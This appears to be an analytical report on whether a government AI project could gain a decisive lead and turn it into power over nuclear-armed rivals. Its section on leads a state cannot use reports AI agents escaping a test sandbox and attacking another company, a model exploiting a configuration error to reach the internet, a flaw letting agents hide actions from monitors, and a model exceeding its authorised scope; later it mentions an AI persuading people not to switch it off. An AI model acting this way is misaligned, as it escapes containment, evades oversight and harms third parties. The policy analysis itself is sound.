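A government that controls an AI project still has to get it well ahead of its nearest rival. One way to measure this lead is in calendar time, as the number of months the rival needs to reach the leader's current level. The other is in capability, as how much better the leader's systems are than the rival's on the same day. If AI speeds up AI research, the gap in capability can grow very large while the gap in calendar time stays the same.

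### What a state can add to a lab

Compute is the easiest contribution to measure. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, an Oxford memo (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal) gives the same American and Chinese figures for the performance of chip clusters in May 2025.

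The research institute Epoch AI made a newer estimate from customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch's finding that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the compute, because it relies on weaker chips and American export controls keep the best ones from it. The American share was only 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, so the gap has been widening.

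These are national shares, and no single project's share comes close. More than 60 of the largest AI data centres, some still under construction, account for only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). A government that wanted most of its country's compute in one project would have to take it from many owners, who use much of it to serve paying customers.

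By a rough calculation, a government that merged four equally large AI labs might add six or seven months to its lead. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that having 16 times as much training compute as China would by itself give the United States a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount, each adds a little over three months. The merger would double the compute behind the government's best model twice, but the government could do this only once. World AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), so a lab that merely kept up with the average would have four times its present compute in 14 months without a merger.

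Electricity and building permission may matter as much as chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A national government could offer its own land, guarantee a power supply or override local objections.

Public funding would contribute less, at least in the United States. Segal compares $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American AI investment in 2024. Public money would matter more if the government told a lab to stop selling its models, because somebody would have to replace the lost revenue.

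A government also has secret data, such as results from weapons tests and intercepted communications. However, most of the data developers use to train frontier models is already public, and Abecassis and colleagues think the most expensive remaining part is expert labelling, which anyone with money can buy. Secret data would therefore probably help more with particular military and intelligence tasks than with general ability.

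Denying chips to rivals enlarges a project's lead by slowing them down. Only a government can do this, because companies cannot impose export controls.

Pooling labs' resources does not create new researchers or ideas. Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta had plenty of compute and data but still struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. A merger would save more compute by stopping labs from repeating each other's experiments than by replacing several large training runs with one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments took the rest. However, the merged project would also lose the benefits of competition.

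### How an intelligence explosion would work

In an intelligence explosion, AI does the research that improves AI, and progress feeds on itself:

1. A lab's AI becomes good enough to do some of its researchers' work, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. The lab runs many copies of the AI, so its research effort grows faster than it could by hiring people.
3. The extra effort produces better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute.
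4. The lab uses those algorithms to train a better model, which takes over more of the research, and the cycle repeats.

Rendall and colleagues add that AI could improve chips, increase chip production and attract more investment. These effects would take longer than a change to software.

Whether the cycle speeds up depends on how much each round adds to the next. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities and ask whether the product is greater than 1:

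return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

If it is, AI progress keeps accelerating even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration and reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. Most writers use the term more loosely.

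They set the first quantity at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, so the product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises a lab's research productivity by more than about 15%.

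Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at roughly 9% per point. They base this on reports from Anthropic's staff that Claude made them four times as productive, and on the roughly 16 points that the best Claude models gained over the relevant period. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and cite a survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

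Suppose, for example, that a lab makes its algorithms 10% more efficient, which raises its model's score by 0.65 points. If each point makes research 9% more productive, productivity rises by almost 6%, which in time makes the algorithms almost 6% better again. The next round adds about 3.4%, the one after that 2%, and the total gain levels off at around 24%. AI would more than double the gain from the original discovery without causing an explosion. If each point raised productivity by more than 15%, each round would add more than the last.

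The 9% is an average over a period that began when AI coding tools gave no clear benefit, so the current figure is probably higher. Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the leading project automates its research T months before its rival and then progresses m times as fast. When the rival automates its own research, the leader is ahead by m × T months of progress at the old pace. With a head start of 4 months, the leader would be 8 months ahead if automation doubled its pace and 40 months ahead if automation made it ten times as fast.

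The calendar lead is still 4 months. The rival has now automated its research too, so at ten times the old pace it covers those 40 months of progress in 4 months, but by then the leader has made further progress. If progress keeps getting faster, the capability gap keeps growing even though the rival is never more than 4 months behind. For example, the leader might work at twice the old pace for 4 months, four times for the next 4 and eight times for the 4 after that, with the rival following the same schedule 4 months later.

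| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's progress, in old-pace months | Rival's progress, in old-pace months | Gap in capability | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 months |
| 8 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 4 months |
| 12 | 56 | 24 | 32 | 4 months |

The result changes if the projects speed up by different amounts or if progress hits a ceiling. If the leader speeds up tenfold but a rival with less compute speeds up only fivefold, the rival needs 8 months to cover the 40 months' worth of progress, so the calendar lead doubles to 8 months. If progress hits a ceiling after those 40 months' worth, the rival reaches it 4 months after the leader and the lead disappears.

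The size of the lead also depends on whether the leader keeps the speed-up to itself. If it sells its research AI to everybody, both projects may speed up tenfold on the same day. The leader is then still ahead by only what used to take 4 months of work, which the rival can now do in 12 days. A project that wants a very large lead therefore has to keep its best research AI secret and use the lead before progress levels off.

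According to *AGI and World Government* (2026), Forethought's research note on what the first AGI project might become, the leading project's advantage depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how well the project can manage without outside suppliers. Forethought thinks that nobody can yet rule out extremes in all three at once.

### Whether a slow take-off could still be enough

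A take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if take-off takes years and many companies take part. He accepted Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain such an advantage.

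He began by noting that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, then a 3-year lead should be enough in a world moving 10 times faster, and a lead of about 4 months in a world moving 100 times faster.

A project could get this far ahead even if all the others together discovered more. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use its own secret discoveries and everything that others publish, so the one with the most secrets progresses fastest. He did not expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times more frequent, because people and institutions would still be much the same. His example was the Soviet bomb, which came four years after the American one despite espionage.

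A 4-month lead would be worth 30 years of industrial-era progress only if progress were 90 times faster than it was then, which is near the top of his range of 10 to 100 times. He also described a scenario with a 6-month lead and compared it to a lead of 15 to 150 years, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified a more serious mistake. He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in calendar time. He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens when every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the second car is soon much less than three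 seconds behind. For example, a rival that needs three years to rediscover the leader's secrets will need less than four months once public research has made everyone ten times faster.

He concluded that his original argument was wrong, but still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He thought it would probably be enough for one company to be doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years. He also quoted Christiano as agreeing that a major world power might pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily".

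Like Christiano's argument about productivity, the correction is weaker when applied to a superpower. A government that controlled several leading labs could classify all their results at once, keeping much more of the progress inside the project. Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario already included a similar situation, in which leading companies kept their work secret and some were state-owned.

### How far behind the rivals are

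The Institute for Progress estimates the American lead over China at about 6.5 months. According to Heffernan, the lead would be about 13 months if Chinese labs did not use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If the United States automated its research 6.5 months before China and this doubled the pace of its progress, it would be 13 months ahead by the time China automated its own. A tenfold increase would put it more than five years ahead.

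Leading American labs are much closer to one another. The AI Index report from Stanford HAI (2026) gives scores from a website where people compare the answers of two models and choose the one they prefer. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, while the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. Under the usual formula for such scores, people would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's only about 58% of the time. Merging the American labs, or restricting all but one of them, would lengthen the project's lead even if its research did not improve, because its closest remaining rivals would be in China.

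These scores may understate the gap in abilities that matter to a state, because they measure which answers people like. Heffernan reports that American and British evaluators tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, and found it far worse at hacking than the newest American models.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, limit the lead one project can hold over everyone else, including countries without a leading lab. Abecassis and colleagues cite measurements by Epoch in which some open models were only about 3 months behind the best closed models in certain capabilities, though they give a lag of more than 6 months for open models in general. The gap was growing again by March 2026, when the best closed model scored 3.3% higher than the best open one, according to Stanford HAI, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

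Companies release open models by choice, so this limit on one project's lead could disappear. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to release open models capable enough to be dangerous. If so, countries that depend on open models would fall further behind just as the leading systems became most valuable.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its own model does. The index runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. At level 4 the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August,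 up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated in more than 90%. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic found no work at level 5, where the AI would identify a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without human involvement.

The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because agents take time and people have to check what they do.

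OpenAI's figures are similarly hard to convert into a pace of progress. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. However, people had to intervene in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

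Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that, if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's ability to review the code is now the bottleneck.

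Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes half of a research project and becomes eight times as fast, the project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. To make research ten times as fast, a lab would have to cut nine-tenths of the time it takes, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

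AI is also improving at parts of research other than coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024, and had nearly solved that test fifteen months later. Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, the models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

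In August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines more compute with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, at 8%. The events of 2026 probably justify higher figures. A doubling of pace looks plausible fairly soon, but nobody has measured anything close to a tenfold increase. The evidence therefore supports a lead of about one year's progress much better than a lead of five years' progress.

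### Compute, experiments and diminishing returns

More AI researchers may not help much if they all need the same chips. Since experiments take most of a lab's research compute, a lab with ten times as many ideas might just have more experiments waiting to run. Economists have tried to measure how far extra research labour can replace experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

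Some better algorithms also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the lower of algorithmic quality and training compute. If compute is 10 and algorithmic quality is 5, capability is 50. Doubling the quality to 10 raises capability to 100. Doubling it again to 20 adds nothing until the lab gets more compute. Recent algorithmic progress has mostly helped the largest training runs, so a lab that automated its research but could not get more chips might soon stall.

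Chip production could limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). This is fast by ordinary standards, but far slower than software might improve in an intelligence explosion.

A compute bottleneck would make a lead smaller but easier to keep. If progress depends mostly on algorithms, the leader can pull ahead very quickly, but a rival can catch up just as quickly by discovering or stealing the same ideas. If progress depends mostly on compute, the leader cannot pull ahead suddenly, but a rival needs data centres as well as ideas to catch up. The United States, with more than 70% of new compute, would have a stronger position if compute were the bottleneck, and its export controls would matter more.

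Diminishing returns are another limit. A program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can never become more than twice as efficient. AI may also improve some parts of model training much faster than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to produce "growth spurts". Each spurt would end when the parts AI cannot improve start to limit overall progress, and the rival would then have time to catch up.

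The improvement may be narrow as well as brief. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in software and mathematics. A project could therefore get far ahead in those areas without gaining a similar lead in diplomacy, military planning or other work where good answers are hard to recognise.

A state project that keeps its best models secret also gives up the revenue from selling them. Companies use such revenue to buy more chips, which help them build the next model. A secret project has to rely on public budgets instead for as long as it wants to stay ahead.

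### Leads that a state cannot use

A state can use a lead only if its AI systems follow its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work.

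On 7 August OpenAI found early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this as a second reason for slowing down. The company moved Astra to more secure research environments, and over the following week the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers made up about 85% of the decline by switching to other models, so the restrictions delayed work on the most capable system much more than they reduced the total amount of research.

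A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after cutting the training systems off from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. Outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

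OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding back models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slowed releases.

The faster research moves, the more progress a project loses by pausing. If a project with a 4-month lead stops for one month and its rival does not, its lead falls to 3 months. When research runs at ten times its earlier pace, that reduces the project's advantage from 40 months of progress at the earlier pace to 30. Supervision also takes time. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action that agents take, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system flags roughly 100,000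 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of them. If a government required people to check much more than this, its project's research would slow towards human speed.

A government that skipped these precautions would avoid slowing down but might not be able to trust the result. An AI that attacks the wrong target during a test could do the same inside a military network. A cautious government would therefore deploy an older model it could control, even if it had a better one in the laboratory. If its newest model is a year ahead of the rival's but the best one it can trust is only two months ahead, the state has a two-month lead for most practical purposes.

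## Turning a technical lead into power over other states

A government with the best AI dominates other governments only if it can use that AI to do something they can't resist or retaliate against. Forethought's note on the first AGI project lists some possibilities, which it calls speculative. The project might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, build up an army, disarm every other military without bloodshed, or manoeuvre other governments into doing what it wants. The Modern War Institute distinguishes a "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm any enemy system from faster science and industry, which would shift the distribution of power through economic growth.

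Most countries have no nuclear weapons. A large enough lead in drones, missiles and surveillance might let a state subdue those that also lack a nuclear-armed ally. World domination also requires power over the nuclear-armed countries, which a technical lead is least likely to provide.

### How nuclear weapons protect a weaker state

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. As long as it keeps this capability, attacking it is suicidal. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider the threat of retaliation a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

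In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, published by RAND, 2025), James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to change this. He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the winner. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but cannot make North Korea stop building them.

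If Fearon is right, the leading state could dominate a nuclear power only with a first strike that destroys nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A better army or a bigger economy would not be enough. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would provide such a capability. Amadori and colleagues quote his prediction that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

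### What a disarming strike has to achieve

The proposed chain begins with AI that finds every nuclear weapon a rival has. The leading state then destroys them all within minutes, or shows that it could, and the rival accepts its terms because it can no longer retaliate. A state that could do this to all other nuclear powers at once, without suffering unacceptable damage, would have a decisive strategic advantage, according to Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

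Nuclear powers arrange their forces to prevent this. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China keep some of their missiles on road-mobile launchers, large trucks that move between hiding places. Britain relies on submarines alone.

Each kind of weapon creates a different problem for the attacker. Missile silos stay in one place, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and its missile can be launched faster than any other. A government that detects incoming missiles may also launch its own before they land, a policy known as launch on warning. Submarines and trucks are easy to destroy once found, but finding them is very hard. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single escaped submarine would probably rule out any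 meaningful victory.

To see how reliable the strike has to be, suppose a country has 200 silos and 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and four submarines at sea with 50 warheads each. That makes 500 warheads on 304 targets. Assume also that the attacker has the same chance of destroying each target, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of surviving warheads | Chance that no warhead survives |
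|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | practically zero |
| 99% | 5 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 97% |

Even a strike that destroyed 99% of its targets would leave five warheads on average, each able to destroy much of a city. The chance that at least one submarine would escape with all 50 of its warheads is 4%.

Real failures would be correlated. If the attacker's software cannot recognise a new type of decoy, for example, it may fail everywhere at once. For the same average reliability, this correlation makes a completely successful strike more likely than the table suggests, but it also raises the chance that a single hidden flaw leaves most of the rival's force intact.

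*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a state must stand to gain before a first strike is worth the risk:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the up-front cost. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 5% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least about 1,900. With a 97% chance, the prize needs to be worth only about 4. The formula treats every failure as equally bad, although one surviving missile would do far less damage than a hundred.

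The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, where it assumes that the winner would dominate in every domain and that the loser therefore could not strike back. But a loser that still has nuclear submarines can strike back, so the paper assumes what Fearon disputes.

The size of the rival's force matters as well. If a country's only nuclear weapons are on one submarine at sea, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each target has a 99% chance of destroying the whole force. AI could therefore endanger the smallest nuclear forces long before it threatened a superpower's.

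### Whether AI could find submarines and mobile launchers

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues in detail that a lead in AI could threaten another state's nuclear deterrent. A moving submarine can leave a faint wake on the surface, which satellites can sometimes detect with synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. In clear weather, satellites with lasers could detect even stationary submarines within about 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then have to follow the submarines, because satellites would reveal their positions only temporarily. The same radar satellites could look for trucks on land.

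AI could help by combining faint signals from many sensors and by making the satellites and drones cheap enough to build in large numbers. Pimpale thinks the cost of building these systems, rather than physics, has made a disarming strike impractical so far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly worry in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI-based intelligence could make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate.

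Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that submarines are very hard to find. The attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks nearly all radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. Underwater drones can't run for long, and searching the whole ocean would take an enormous number of them, some in waters where the rival could sabotage them.

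Defenders can also make the search harder without matching the attacker's AI. They can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, or drive the real ones faster. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, added that a government in a crisis could shoot down satellites to create gaps in surveillance. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that countries afraid of having their missile submarines found at sea could keep them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy navy could not reach them.

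Fearon mainly argues that nobody could know beforehand that a disarming strike would work. Thousands of steps involving sensors, software, missiles and crews would all have to go right the first time. No state can rehearse an attack on a rival's real submarines, whereas an air traffic system runs every day and can improve with experience. He cites Edward Geist, who argues that some problems in combining sensor data may be impossible for any computer to solve in the time available. Fearon therefore sees no way for even a very capable AI to estimate the probability of success reliably.

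Fearon's argument is most convincing when the rival has a large and varied force and time to respond, as Russia and China have had so far. It is less convincing if the rival fails to notice the danger. At times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well, partly because the Soviets were slow to make them quieter. That never made a disarming strike possible, but it shows that a nuclear power can leave a weakness unfixed for years. Lalwani also acknowledged that very fast AI progress could change the calculation.

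Some of Fearon's critics think he underestimates superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason to avoid certainty, but not to expect disarmament to succeed, since a more intelligent planner still needs hardware in the right places and information that the rival is hiding.

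### Missile defence

In this chain, AI makes interceptors cheap and accurate, the leading state becomes able to stop nearly every missile its rival could fire, and the rival can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. The defence could be much less effective if the leading state struck first. If the attacker in the example destroys each target with 99% reliability and can also shoot down 90% of the surviving warheads, the chance that no warhead reaches it rises from 5% to about 71%.

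Missile defence is difficult because it has to detect a launch, follow perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them, all in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy mentioned an American plan that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. The system might block North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defence affordable. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralising it. A defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop each $1 million missile would lose a spending contest, but would win it if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000. Aschenbrenner similarly imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

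Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about 10 times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but his example needs interceptors to become 100 times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, and the defender would still be worse off if the attacker added cheap decoys.

Even a tenfold reduction would be hard to achieve by automating office work alone. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and another 21–22% on administration and sales. If AI made all of this free, production would still cost 31–51% of the original total, so the product would be only two to three times cheaper. He expects components to become cheaper too. For example, a device that helps a satellite work out its orientation can cost over $100,000, though its physical parts may cost only a few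 thousand. Such savings would have to cut production costs by roughly 70–80% to reach his tenfold figure.

The biggest weakness of a missile shield is that nuclear weapons can be delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon asks why a state facing a good missile shield would not smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, as traffickers do with huge volumes of drugs. A leading state would have to block all these methods and be confident that it had done so.

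### Cyber operations

A state might use cyber operations to disarm a rival without destroying its weapons. AI could find unknown flaws in the networks that warn of attacks and transmit orders, and the attacker could exploit those flaws to cut leaders off from their forces so that the country could not fire back. Even if the attack only delayed retaliation, it could still help by giving the attacker time to find the rival's submarines and truck-mounted launchers and strike them with missiles.

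Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to break into launch-on-warning systems outright. He expects AI that finds software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, to be more useful for confusing or delaying these systems, or for making a government trust them less.

Winter-Levy described further problems to 80,000 Hours. An attacker would probably need lasting access to the rival's command network. The rival could discover the intrusion and mistake it for the start of a first strike. For the same reason, the attacker cannot test its malware on the real network, so it has to practise on a model that is only as accurate as its knowledge of a system the rival keeps secret.

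American nuclear command consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Fearon recommends physically separating more of these systems from outside networks and using printed code tables alongside encryption. An AI might then try to bribe, threaten or manipulate the people inside the command system. Fearon says he has no answer to an AI that could reliably control such people's minds, but thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in that case.

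Cutting off the leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if the leadership appeared to be gone.

The main weakness of using cyberattacks to gain power over another state is that the victim can repair its networks. The attacker has to destroy the victim's weapons or overthrow its government before that happens. Against conventional forces, a temporary effect may be enough. Fearon thinks a state that could disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own would temporarily gain a large advantage, though he does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides can break into each other's systems, neither can trust its own equipment, which may make starting a war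 less attractive.

### Making a rival believe the threat

A state that wants its rival to submit without a war has to convince the rival that it could carry out the strike. If the leading state keeps its methods secret, the rival has little reason to believe that its own submarines can be found. The leading state could prove its ability, for example by publishing the positions of several submarines, but the rival would then know that they are exposed and could change its patrols, add decoys or put more missiles elsewhere. The leading state would have to show that it can still find the submarines before it could repeat its threat.

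Leaders who make such a threat must also believe they could carry it out. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and wondered whether he would simply accept that. A rival that expects the president to doubt the AI can refuse his demands.

AI also makes it harder for two states to agree on which is stronger. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is difficult to count, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. The leading state may therefore think it has already won while its rival sees no reason to give in.

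*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) mentions recent experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could seem more credible because humans had less control over them. This could also help the weaker side, since a credible system for automatic retaliation makes a first strike less attractive.

A rival that does believe the threat may still react by arming itself. Defense One's 2018 article *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* described RAND workshops with participants from nuclear security, AI, government and industry. The resulting report warned that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles could seriously undermine a state's sense of security. Such a state might build more weapons, prepare to fire them earlier or, in the worst case, attack first.

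### Economic and industrial growth

In the growth channel, AI does most of the work in laboratories, factories and offices, and the leading state's economy becomes much larger than any other country's. The state can then build larger armed forces, finance allies and cut rivals off from its markets, until other countries have to do as it says.

Fearon thinks nuclear weapons prevent a state from turning greater wealth into conquest. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, according to Winter-Levy, but there are limits to what the United States can make Russia do. When Russia cares enough about an issue, it can always threaten moves that raise the risk of nuclear war.

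That comparison may not hold for much larger differences in wealth. A state whose economy is a hundred times the size of its rival's can afford an interceptor for every missile, even if each interceptor costs ten times as much as the missile it stops. The rival would then have to rely on smuggled bombs, torpedoes or hidden submarines. These could still deter an invasion, but extreme wealth would weaken nuclear deterrence more than Fearon's examples suggest.

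Growth would bring more power over countries without nuclear weapons, and in disputes that nuclear powers do not consider vital. Fearon expects that states that use AI well on the battlefield could seize some marginal territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. Better targeting could also help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But if several states have the technology, Fearon expects it to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

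### Persuasion and favourable deals

A state with a lead in AI might also gradually persuade other countries to do what it wants, without using force. It could use AI to find the arguments, messages and messengers most likely to sway each foreign official or voter.

Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence might simply persuade people not to switch it off. They also cite a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues whose main claim is its title, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

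Even an AI that persuades people better than any expert might not be able to persuade a government to submit to another state, because the country could lose its independence and its leaders their jobs or lives. Ministers can also consult advisers, wait for months and listen to opponents who have persuasive AI of their own. The weakest step in this pathway is therefore the one from changing many individual minds to changing a decision that a state makes this carefully. A government may find it easier to turn the people of another country against each other than to unite them behind a foreign demand. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could quickly get a large majority to believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead.

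A leading state could gain power through deals, which rely more on other countries' interests than on persuasion. It could offer new medicines, cheap goods or protection to countries that agree not to build their own advanced AI. Those countries might accept because they would otherwise fall further behind. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who hopes that democracies could use their lead in AI to create an "eternal 1991", in which they keep their advantage.

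A deal of this kind fails if the other country does not trust the leading state to keep it. The more a country gives up, the less it can do if the leading state later changes the terms. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, which would make a deal safer to accept. Such commitments would also restrain the leading state, so the deals that rivals are most likely to accept give the leading state less power.

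### From inventions to working forces

Even if an AI can design a weapon in a day, the design doesn't threaten other states until factories have built the weapon and soldiers or machines can use it. Fearon describes a series of delays, starting with the many small decisions engineers have to make to set up factories and production processes. The armed forces then have to decide where to put the weapon, who commands it and how it works with everything else. Many of these decisions create winners and losers, so people resist them or hide information. He concludes that the most important military advantage from AI may go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best.

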